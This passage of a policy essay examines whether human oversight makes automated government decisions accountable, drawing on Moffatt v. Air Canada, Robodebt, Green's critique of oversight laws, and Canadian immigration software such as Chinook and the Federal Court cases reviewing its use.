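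In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, which consisted of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

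The decision fits the second premise well. If the chatbot had been legally responsible for its own words, Moffatt would have had a claim against something with no money. But the third premise looks wrong, because the tribunal held the company liable even though no human had been in the loop. What little explanation there was came from an employee who had not been involved in the chat. In February 2023 the employee read Moffatt's screenshot and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

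The airline also produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that it had no better figure and accepted Moffatt's estimate of $380 each way. A benefits tribunal with the power to draw similar inferences could find for the woman whenever the department failed to explain her score. The department would then have a strong reason to keep good records, regardless of who had taken part.

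It was an easy case, however, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the airline's own page contradicted that answer, and nobody needed to know why the chatbot had given it. Explaining why a model gave a disabled applicant 43 instead of 51 is harder, and a person who had worked on the model would help. The ruling is also a small claims decision. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Steve Hedley of University College Cork, in the mailing-list thread *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), thought the analysis rather superficial. The sum involved, $812.02, is also too small to deter an airline. The case shows that an organisation can be held accountable without a human participant, at least when the mistake is plain and the loss is small.

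### What Australia lost when officers stopped checking

Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme described earlier, better supports the argument. The government had compared tax records with recipients' reported income for years before the scheme began. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers used to manually review the files with the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 a year, and look for relevant information.

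Robodebt replaced much of this work with an averaging calculation. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the department divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His income for the year was $26,000, so the method assigned him $1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which he had truthfully reported no income. An officer who asked his employer for the dates he worked would have seen the mistake at once.

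About 526,000 people received debt notices. Compliance officers, who previously reviewed 20,000 files a year, would have needed 26 years to review that many. In 2020 the government reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero. A royal commission reported in July 2023 and found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to APRA's official overview, *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024). IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the key message as "There should have been a human in the loop."

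That summary is a bit too simple. BTW Media points out that the scheme had several versions, some with more staff involvement than others, and that it ran on rules and data matching, not AI. Some of the people involved could also do very little. In an account from a Senate committee's report, which barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces, staff said that the computer started the calls to a woman and that they couldn't override it. At most, they could offer to reduce the amount she had to repay.

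Some people did have the authority to reject a debt, and used it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of an appeals tribunal struck down income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme still continued until 2019. Each ruling corrected one person's debt without changing the method. Human review at the appeal stage would have achieved much more if someone at the monitoring stage had been obliged to act on the rulings.

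The failure also began with people. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, one was a general manager who intentionally misled officials in another department during the preparation of a cabinet submission in 2015. His involvement at the purpose stage made things worse.

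Robodebt therefore supports a narrower claim than the argument makes. The old officers were useful because they looked for facts missing from the tax records. If the department had kept them but told them to divide by 26, they would have signed the same unlawful debts. The people who took part also turned out not to be good at explaining what had happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence that it relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents.

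### How the nearest person gets the blame

Being involved in an AI system's use can also make someone answer for decisions that other people made. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on national television, when the detective and his commanding officer had already been disciplined. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to deploy it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although it was known to be bad at recognizing Black faces.

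Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher whom Green cites, calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck while driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since she had been looking at her phone and nobody else could have braked in the last few seconds. But she had very little control over what came before. She did not design a car that relied on a human to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, and Uber had decided to send out one operator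 per car instead of two.

Defenders of a human at every stage can fairly reply that, in both cases, the last person involved was blamed because they were the easiest to find. If the rules had also required a named person to approve the design, the testing and the launch, a court would have had other people to question. But this works only if the court can call those people and the law gives them duties, since a list of names alone would not have stopped the Detroit chief from blaming the detective.

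The benefits officer's position is similar to the detective's. Her name is on the refusal, and when Canadian courts review an officer's decision, they look at the reasons given for it, whoever set the score. If her managers allow her forty seconds per file, a rule that makes her answerable for each refusal mainly protects them. Green thinks that operators should not escape all responsibility, but that their responsibility should depend on whether anyone could reasonably expect them to do the job.

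### Reviewers who saw the warning

Police say that on February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then a teaching assistant and five students at the secondary school, before committing suicide. OpenAI had known about the suspect's ChatGPT account since the previous June. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that an automated system flagged posts about gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The company banned the account but contacted the police only after the shooting.

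OpenAI's process would have met a legal requirement for human review alone, because software flagged the posts and people who knew what they contained decided what to do. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, also drawing on the Journal, reports that some employees urged the company to notify the authorities and its leaders decided against it. If that is right, the people who were most worried lacked the authority to act.

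In The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI says that it refers users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it saw no credible or imminent planning. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company says it does not report more people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting raises privacy concerns.

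Even fairly accurate reviewers could report many harmless people to the police. Suppose they review 20,000 flagged accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers report eight of the ten, along with 5% of everyone else, the police receive about 1,000 reports of harmless people, or 125 for every dangerous person reported. It's also unclear whether a report would have prevented this attack, since police had already visited the suspect's home several times over mental health concerns and had at one point removed firearms.

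Still, OpenAI set the threshold itself. As far as the reports show, no law specified when the dozen employees had to call the police, and nobody outside the company was in a position to ask why they hadn't. Their involvement became useful for accountability only afterwards. Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that it had failed to warn the police. OpenAI can't claim that nobody there knew about the posts, because employees had read and argued about them, but the lawsuit may still have to settle whether the company owed anyone a warning.

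A duty to report would have given the worried employees a requirement to cite when their leaders disagreed. But if a company is liable only for what its reviewers have seen, it has an incentive to employ fewer reviewers. The duty would therefore also have to require companies to review conversations, for instance by having someone read every one that the software rates as a serious threat.

### Many signatures and no owner

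Involving a human at every stage can make it harder to say who is answerable for the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a term Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, each contribution may be too small or too reasonable to blame anyone for, even if the outcome is terrible.

Suppose the woman has a rare illness and the benefits department requires a signature at every stage. The data manager signs an inventory noting that the old files include few cases like hers. The engineer reads this but keeps the cut-off at 50, because an officer will look at every refusal. The tester finds acceptable error rates for all the large groups and leaves the small ones to the monitoring team. The senior official approves the launch because the test results were good. The officer then confirms the refusal, since the department has tested the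 software and a senior official has approved it. When a tribunal asks what went wrong, each of them can show that they did their job and had grounds for relying on somebody else.

Adding more signatures won't help here and may make each signer less careful, because they have more colleagues to rely on. The problem is worse when the signers work for different organisations. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, lists the number of parties who develop, deploy and use these systems as one reason to doubt that existing ways of holding people accountable are adequate.

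Something like this happened with Robodebt, which sent debt notices to more than half a million people. According to Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, the anti-corruption commission did not find Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015, to be corrupt. It attributed his failure to realise that officials' advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The commission cleared four of the six people referred to it and found the other two corrupt, but it will not refer those findings to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. The investigation ended without criminal charges.

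The usual reply is that one person, the owner, should answer for the whole system, and every stage should keep records for her. She doesn't need to have worked on the data or the testing, but she does need the power to block a launch, the budget to fix what the tests find, and a log of who decided what. If the tribunal asks about the woman's refusal, the owner has to explain it and can't just blame the tester. Her department can then use the records to work out whether the tester was at fault.

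Canada's federal directive partly adopts this arrangement by making one official responsible. The arrangement has weaknesses. A system can easily outlast the official who approved it, so the responsibility has to pass to a successor along with the records. An owner who can't make a supplier disclose anything takes the blame for failures she can't control. An owner can also say, perhaps truthfully, that her staff misled her. Morrison's case suggests that she should also have a duty to check what they tell her, for example by commissioning a test from people who don't report to the project team.

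Lazcoz and de Hert reach a similar position from European data protection law. They argue for treating human intervention less as an individual's right and more as a way for the organisation to comply with the law and prove that it has. The organisation remains accountable. Levitina builds on this and wants organisations to assess their human reviewers as well as the software, including the reviewers' qualifications, knowledge and even moral character. An organisation would then have to show that its reviewers were good at the job, as well as that they took part.

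This reply fixes the argument, but the argument then no longer supports human involvement at every stage. If accountability depends on an owner with authority and records from every stage, the department needs people only at the stages that require judgment. At other stages, such as confirming that attachments have uploaded, an automatic log may work just as well.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

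Green thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about American risk assessment tools. He uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, so the term covers the officer but not the tester or the senior official.

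Twenty of the documents, including the bill that became Quebec's Law 25, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means or protect the people subject to them. Fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion, and Green puts Canada's federal directive in this group because it requires a human to make the final decision for high-impact systems. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" involvement, but none defines the word precisely.

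His first criticism is that most research suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them, a claim that depends on experiments with human reviewers. His second, about accountability, is that having a human there to catch mistakes makes officials and the public feel safe using software they would otherwise have rejected. Its vendors can also take credit when it works and blame the operator when it doesn't. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected to it, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

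Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough. This objection is persuasive because the court used the judge's presence as a reason not to examine the software closely, even though it had doubts about it.

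The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Green shows that officials and companies have used human oversight as an excuse, but he doesn't compare places that require it with places that don't, so it is unclear how often the requirement leads a government to adopt software it would otherwise have refused. He found his documents by searching recent legislation, academic writing and news stories, and included ten about two tools that he describes as notably controversial. His counts are therefore better evidence of which kinds of policy exist than of how common each kind is.

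### His alternative

Green would require an agency to justify software before using it, at least for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to explain in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm. He would prohibit some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the software was. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how far independent evidence shows that the software can be trusted.

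| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Software is less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, with software only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **Software is more trustworthy** | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Checking an applicant's age against a fixed limit belongs in the bottom left, and too much human involvement there could make the results worse. Deciding whether a rare illness prevents someone from working belongs on the right. If the department couldn't show that its score was reliable for rare illnesses, an officer would have to decide those cases without seeing the score.

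If people and software are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people first, because they are quick and cheap, then with the officials who would use the system. Suppose the benefits department takes 1,000 old applications for which it knows the right answer. Officers working alone get 900 right, the software alone gets 930, and officers who see the software's recommendation get 910. The officers do slightly better with the software than without it, but worse than the software alone, because their overrides introduce more errors than they correct. A department with these results could not honestly describe its officers as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. Green found no policy that required a test like this before launch.

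The agency would then publish its justification, and a democratic body or the public would have to approve it. His model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded to them. If the system later did harm, the officials who signed the justification would have to explain why the agency had adopted it.

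The Canadian directive currently requires a human to make the final decision when a system is rated Level III, and the department may assume that the human helps. Green's proposal would require the department to prove this before launching the system.

### What can be said against the alternative

The proposal holds software to a standard that most human decisions have never met. Benefits officers working alone also make mistakes and treat similar people differently, and few departments have measured how often. If a new system would halve the number of wrong refusals, two years of experiments and hearings would leave many people without money they were entitled to. Green replies that agencies can reject an algorithm and still reform in other ways. He is right, but the department may not have another reform ready. A fairer test would measure both the proposed system and what the department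 does now, and compare the results.

An experiment may also reveal little about ordinary working days, because officers who know researchers are watching will probably read more carefully than they do months into a backlog. Green accepts that results depend on local details and can change over time, and he asks agencies to keep monitoring after launch. The benefits department could repeat its test every year with planted files, and would learn more from that than from one good result before launch.

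Public approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on. While Robodebt's cabinet submission was being prepared, an official misled another department. A department determined to get its system approved could write an equally misleading justification for a city council or parliamentary committee, whose members may lack the time or expertise to notice. Green concedes that how to involve the public properly remains an open problem. Independent experts would help. The royal commission wanted a body to review automated decisions, and wanted business rules and algorithms open to expert scrutiny, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

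Approval before launch also doesn't help an applicant whose payslip the software misreads three years later. She needs someone who will review her file and has the authority to pay her. Green doubts that a right to human review achieves much, because it leaves the burden on the applicant and the reviewer may still get it wrong. He doesn't want to abolish human oversight, though, and suggests studying ways to improve it, such as requiring a supervisor to approve overrides.

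Lazcoz and de Hert share much of Green's scepticism and say that human intervention is "not a panacea", but they would keep it as a legal requirement and have organisations use their data protection impact assessments to show that it is meaningful. The main difference is that Green would have organisations convince a public body. An organisation can assess its own reviewers quickly and repeatedly, but it has a strong incentive to approve them. A public body has less reason to be lenient, though it would see the system far less often. For a benefit that 400,000 people apply for each year, a department could reasonably be required to do both, by testing its officers annually and giving the results to an outside body that can suspend the system.

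## Who decides when an officer relies on software: immigration and the Canadian courts

The Federal Court, which is independent of the immigration department, already reviews the decisions of Canadian officers who rely on software, though only one decision at a time. It received more than 28,000 immigration cases in 2025, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which decides visa applications, uses software to sort them, summarize them and approve parts of them. It says that only an officer can refuse anyone. In its first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, IRCC promises to keep human oversight "every step of the way", which comes close to promising a human at every stage. Moosapeta and Shank (2026) reported the strategy's publication in February 2026 in *Canada’s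 immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*.

### One application for a visitor visa

Suppose a retired teacher in Nairobi applies online for a visa to visit her daughter in Calgary. Software compares her file with a set of rules before any officer opens it. If the software classes her case as routine, it finds her eligible, meaning she meets the conditions for a visitor visa. Routine cases include certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). An officer then checks whether she is admissible, for instance whether she has a criminal record, and makes the final decision.

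The rules come partly from past decisions. In 2017, senior managers approved using AI models to generate "if-then" rules for visitor visas, and since 2018 IRCC has used machine learning to find patterns in officers' earlier decisions. A hypothetical rule might be that an applicant who has visited Canada twice and left on time is eligible. IRCC considers systems that keep learning on their own generally unsuitable for deciding applications, because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce.

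The department started with applications from China and India in 2018 and added every other country in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. By the department's own count, automation built in this way has assessed more than 7 million applications across its programmes.

If the teacher has never been to Canada, the software may well not find her eligible. It then assigns her file to an officer based on how complex it looks and adds a note summarizing her basic information. A separate tool, launched in 2023, looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud and identifies new applications that may need more checks. Its output does not go directly to the officer who decides the case, so that nobody refuses her just because the tool flagged her. This is better than the visible "enhanced checks" label in the benefit example.

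How much the software can do depends on the type of application. The table draws on IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Application | What software can do by itself | Where its rules come from |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from abroad | Find a routine applicant eligible | Officers and advanced analytics |
| Permanent residence for a spouse or partner | Find a routine applicant and sponsor eligible | Officers and advanced analytics |
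| Work permit extension or post-graduation work permit | Find a routine applicant eligible | Officers |
| Privately sponsored refugee | Approve the sponsor's part of a routine case | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorization | Approve some applications outright | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary measure) | Approve some applications outright | Officers |
| Study permit | Sort files among officers | Officers |

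So no officer takes part in the decision for some travel authorizations and some Ukrainian applicants. Under the strategy's charter, AI systems "never run autonomously". The department could answer that these two systems are not AI because they only follow rules that officers wrote. That is a fair answer about the charter, but it makes the promise of oversight at every step depend on what counts as AI. The federal directive avoids this problem by covering automated systems of any kind.

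### Why only an officer may refuse

Section 186.1(5), which Parliament added to the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) in 2015, lets the minister use an automated system "to make a decision or determination" under the Act. An officer may do the same with any system the minister makes available. The subsection has no exception for refusals and does not require anyone to check the result.

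The federal directive does not fill the gap either. The department told Parliament in IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) that its models for overseas visitor visas and for spouses already in Canada were at Level II, where the directive lets a system decide without a human. The ban on automated refusals is therefore the department's own policy. A future minister could drop it without asking Parliament, although the department would have to reassess the systems' impact first.

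The policy is sensible because the two kinds of mistake affect different people. If the software wrongly finds the teacher eligible, she loses nothing, and an officer still looks at her file before she gets a visa. If it wrongly refused her, she might miss the birth of a grandchild. The department would also have to explain the refusal, while successful applicants rarely ask for an explanation. IRCC gives a related reason for avoiding opaque models, which is that applicants are entitled to a meaningful explanation and a transparent way to appeal.

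Sorting can still influence who gets refused. Suppose 100,000 people apply and officers who read every file would refuse 30,000. If the software removes 40,000 strong applications, the officers will refuse half of the remaining 60,000. The teacher's file is no weaker than before, but it now reaches an officer who refuses every second applicant and can infer that the software did not find her eligible. The department recognizes this risk and teaches officers that an application should not fail just because a tool did not approve it. This training is a reasonable precaution, but the department would need to measure refusal rates to know whether it works. It could withhold automatic approval from a random sample of routine files and see how many of those applicants the officers refuse.

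The model can also reproduce past prejudice, as in the benefit example. If officers once refused too many first-time travellers from Kenya, the software would not refuse the teacher, but she would wait longer and face closer scrutiny than a similar applicant from elsewhere. For visitor records, which extend a stay in Canada, IRCC regularly checks that the tool's results are consistent with those of a full human review. That check would detect a model that had departed from the officers' standards, but it would miss a bad standard that the model had learned from them.

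The teacher would struggle to find out whether any of this had happened to her. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told Jagannathan in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. The records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part. The same article describes a University of Toronto study that compared the department's impact assessment for visa sorting with thousands of posts on Canadian immigration forums. The researchers found people guessing at bank balances and property requirements from other applicants' results, and delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. In its assessment, the department rated such harms as moderate and reversible at most. A higher rating could have triggered the directive's requirement that a human make the final decision.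 People who post on forums are probably not typical applicants, so the study is better evidence of what applicants don't know than of how the model treats them.

### Chinook and the time officers have

The officer who opens the teacher's file may read it through Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that the department developed in 2018 to handle growing numbers of temporary applications. It copies information from the main case system into a spreadsheet so that officers don't have to switch between several slow screens. Chinook uses no AI, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024).

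Two of Chinook's modules matter most in court. The Federal Court described both in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Module 3 arranges facts such as age and marital status in columns, and officers can open the original documents while they use it. Module 4 offers prewritten reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the applicant.

This makes some reasons easier to give than others. An officer who wants to refuse the teacher because her family ties in Kenya seem weak can use a standard paragraph, but he has to write his own explanation of why he gave little weight to her pension and her house in Nairobi. A careful officer will write it, but a long queue gives officers a reason to leave it out.

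Immigration lawyers say this has happened. Jacqueline Bonisteel told Global News that five years ago a refusal showed some sign that an officer had engaged with the evidence, but that almost every refusal now contains "canned lines". Nalini Reddy said an officer refused one of her clients because the woman's family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. The woman's partner was Canadian, but her children, other family and friends were all in the Philippines. The minister's press secretary replied that trained officers decide every refusal after a full human review, and that AI plays no part in the decisions.

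The lawyers also point to the court's workload, which rose from about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 to 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025. The department attributes the increase to record numbers of decisions and to having more applicants than places. This explanation is probably at least partly right, since more refusals would lead to more court cases even if every officer read every page. Chinook also came into use three years before the first sharp rise. The lawyers' case would be stronger if they could show that the court was setting aside a growing share of refusals, especially from offices that had recently started using the tool.

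The lawyers' impressions and the department's assurances do not establish how long officers spend on a file. A published impact assessment might help. Officers have used Chinook, IRCC's spreadsheet tool, for years, but IRCC lists its assessment of the tool as "in progress".

### What a refused applicant can argue

If the officer refuses the teacher's application, she can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Three parts of Canadian administrative law apply to the officer's use of software.

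The oldest rule is that a person to whom the law gives a power must exercise it. An officer can break this rule by letting someone else decide, or by "fettering" his discretion, which means treating a policy as binding when he was free to depart from it. The Federal Court treats a fettered decision as automatically unreasonable because the officer did not use the power he had. An officer who believed he had to follow a software recommendation would seem to make the same mistake.

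Section 186.1 weakens this argument in immigration cases. If the minister may use a system to make a decision, the teacher cannot win simply by proving that a system made it. Her better argument would be that the officer meant to decide for himself but wrongly thought the software's answer bound him. The section covers only the minister and officers, and the law is less clear for other decision-makers. Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions* lists how far a tribunal may delegate its decisions to AI among the questions that remain mostly unresolved.

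The duty of fairness concerns procedure, such as whether an applicant had a chance to answer an accusation. Officers owe visa applicants only a limited duty, because applicants have no unqualified right to enter Canada and most can apply again. An officer usually doesn't have to warn them of a weakness in their application or ask for a missing explanation. The duty grows if the officer doubts that an applicant is telling the truth. The teacher could therefore complain if the officer thought her bank statement was forged and didn't tell her, but probably not because he failed to mention the sorting software.

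That leaves the officer's reasons for a judge to review. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a reasonable decision must rest on a coherent chain of reasoning and be justified in light of the facts and the law. The judge starts with the officer's reasons and asks whether the reasoning "adds up". The judge doesn't reweigh the evidence, and the applicant must prove a flaw serious enough to make the decision unreasonable. Courts also presume that the officer considered everything in the file, even documents the officer didn't mention. The teacher can overcome that presumption if the officer ignored something important in the reasons. For instance, the officer might write that the teacher has no reason to return to Kenya and not mention her husband there.

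### What the Federal Court has decided

In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, decided in March 2023, the Federal Court reviewed the refusal of a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur who wanted to start an elevator business. He argued that AI, meaning the Chinook software, had produced the refusal. Justice Henry Brown replied that the evidence showed a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the department denies that Chinook is AI. He considered only whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

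This was an easy case because someone had evidently read the business plan. The officer objected in the notes that the planned salary for an engineer was below the provincial average, that the business had no evidence of clients to support a forecast profit of over $540,000, and that the budget left out a warehouse. The ruling is less convincing as a general rule because many refusals contain nothing so specific.

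Later applicants tried narrower arguments. As of July 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) surveyed the main rulings up to *Mehrara*. An earlier case, *Ocran*, appears in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*.

| Case | What went wrong, or allegedly did | What the court knew about the officer's work | Result |
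|---|---|---|---|
| *Ocran* (2022) | The official record lacked the Chinook spreadsheets | The department had not kept them | Dismissed on other grounds, with this question left open |
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | AI made the decision | An officer had decided and left detailed notes | Argument rejected |
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook extracted facts and generated notes too quickly for a fair assessment | No evidence that the tool had made the officer miss anything | Argument rejected |
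| *Safarian* (2023) | The notes were largely standard text, apparently from Chinook | Only what the notes showed | Refusal set aside because the reasons were illogical |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer did not respond to a detailed study plan | The officer had used Chinook | Inadequate consideration, but no finding that Chinook caused it |
| *Mehrara* (2024) | Chinook fettered the officer, and its records were missing | A sworn statement from the officer, but no Chinook working material | Refusal set aside because of the reasons; both arguments about Chinook rejected |

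*Mehrara* contains the fullest argument about the officer's own work. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study for a master's degree in management in British Columbia and bring her son. Her production business had closed during the pandemic, and she said she needed management skills to build a new one. The officer could not see why a self-employed person with a business to maintain would want to study, and doubted that she would go home. According to the notes, the officer had used "Chinook 3+".

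Her lawyers tried to show that the officer had barely looked at the file. They calculated how much time the officer could have spent on it, and pointed out that the officer's sworn statement closely resembled one from another officer in a different case. They also filed 1,105 pages of evidence from William Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies automation. Justice Battista admitted the useful parts of Tao's evidence and disregarded the legal argument in it. He called the fettering claim speculative because the time estimate rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed, and lawyers might have suggested the similar wording to both officers.

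The lawyers then asked him to stop presuming that officers who use Chinook have read everything. He declined, because the presumption saves officers from having to discuss every document, and applicants can rebut it fairly easily when a decision doesn't mention important evidence. Mehrara rebutted it by showing that the officer's decision contradicted her study plan without explaining why, so he set the decision aside.

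The missing records are the least satisfactory part of the case. The department does not keep some of what Chinook generates, so Mehrara's lawyers did not ask the court to order its release. The judge thought they should have asked anyway, but decided he did not need the material because the mismatch between Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons was enough. As Karas and Asadi note, he also warned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice, particularly where it includes risk indicators. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology.

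Applicants are in a difficult position because the court wants proof that the software affected the officer, while the department holds most of the evidence and deletes part of it. Mehrara's estimate of the officer's time was speculative, but a department that logged how long officers kept each file open could have quickly refuted it.

### Whether the court examines the officer or the reasons

In these cases the court judged the reasons, and the quality of the officer's involvement mattered only where it showed in the reasons. *Khosravi* came closest to examining how the officer worked. Justice Grammond observed that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. But the applicant succeeded because of what the officer failed to answer, and the judge did not have to decide what the officer had seen on screen.

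This approach has advantages for applicants. The teacher does not have to understand the sorting model or prove what the officer was thinking. If the refusal ignores her husband in Kenya, she can win using only her application and the letter. The approach also protects her from a careless officer who used no software.

But under this approach, a court can uphold a decision to which the officer contributed almost nothing. Suppose an officer spends forty seconds on each file and adapts a standard paragraph that happens to suit the teacher's case. The reasons are coherent and nothing in her evidence contradicts them, so a judge would probably uphold the refusal. Another officer might read everything for half an hour, reach a sound conclusion, write two vague lines and lose in court. In *Mehrara*, the judge treated the presence or absence of relevant analysis in the reasons as enough to establish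 whether the officer had considered the evidence. That test is useful only as long as officers find it hard to write specific reasons without reading the file.

An applicant who wins in court also gets only another decision by an officer, not a visa. Andrew Koltun, a lawyer in Ontario, told Global News about an Afghan client who won because an officer had not reviewed all the evidence. The next decision copied the first one's reasons, including the error. The client went back to court and had waited more than a year and a half without getting a hearing date. As with the Australian tribunal rulings on Robodebt, each judgment corrects one file and does not oblige the department to change the software or the time that officers get.

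*Fair process* (2025), a thesis on automated immigration decisions, argues that courts have struggled to review these decisions for fairness. It recommends writing procedural protections into the immigration statute so that officials get decisions right the first time. Such protections would help people who never reach a judge. For example, Parliament could give applicants a right to know that software had sorted their files, which the current duty of fairness probably doesn't include.

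### When software helps to write the refusal

Generative AI makes it much easier to produce specific reasons. In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked at McMaster University in Ontario. Powell (2026), relying on the Toronto Star's report, writes in *When AI gets it wrong* that the refusal letter said her job did not match the experience she had claimed and described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done such work or claimed to.

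The letter said that the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer asked how any human being could have read the description and believed it matched his client. The department reopened the file after he requested reconsideration, so no judge has ruled on the refusal. The false duties may have come from the AI or from a mix-up with another file, but in either case the officer's check failed to catch them.

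The department's statements on generative AI are hard to reconcile. The minister's briefing note of the same month rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but the next point in the note lists generative AI for creating summaries among the technologies the department uses. Early in 2026, the department gave employees an internal chatbot for writing, summarizing and analysis. Perhaps officials regard a summary as clerical work, but under the government's guide to the federal directive, a summary is more than clerical if an officer relies on it to decide whether someone is eligible.

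Adé's case was easier because the mistake was absurd, and both her lawyer and a judge applying *Vavilov* could see it at once. A better system would get her job right, mention her research and employer, and give a plausible reason for refusing her. The letter would read as if an officer had studied the file closely, whether or not anyone had. A court that looks only at the reasons would find such a refusal harder to fault than the canned lines lawyers complain about now.

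The court can still catch invented material when somebody checks it. In November 2026, Mach (2026) reported in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that a Federal Court judge had found that an invented citation undermined a decision against a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. A false citation doesn't prove that anyone used AI, since people also misremember cases. A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but only the department can show whether an officer opened an applicant's employment records.

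The department could keep that evidence at little cost. It could save the summary the officer saw, the text that software proposed, the officer's changes to that text and a log of the documents opened. An applicant who suspected a token review could then ask the court to order the release of these records, as the judge in *Mehrara* suggested. In Adé's case, the log would at least have shown whether the officer who verified her job description had opened the documents she sent to prove it.

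## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An immigration officer verified the letter that credited Kémy Adé with a job she had never done. One letter doesn't show how often officers miss such mistakes, or how often they change a correct result from the software to a wrong one.

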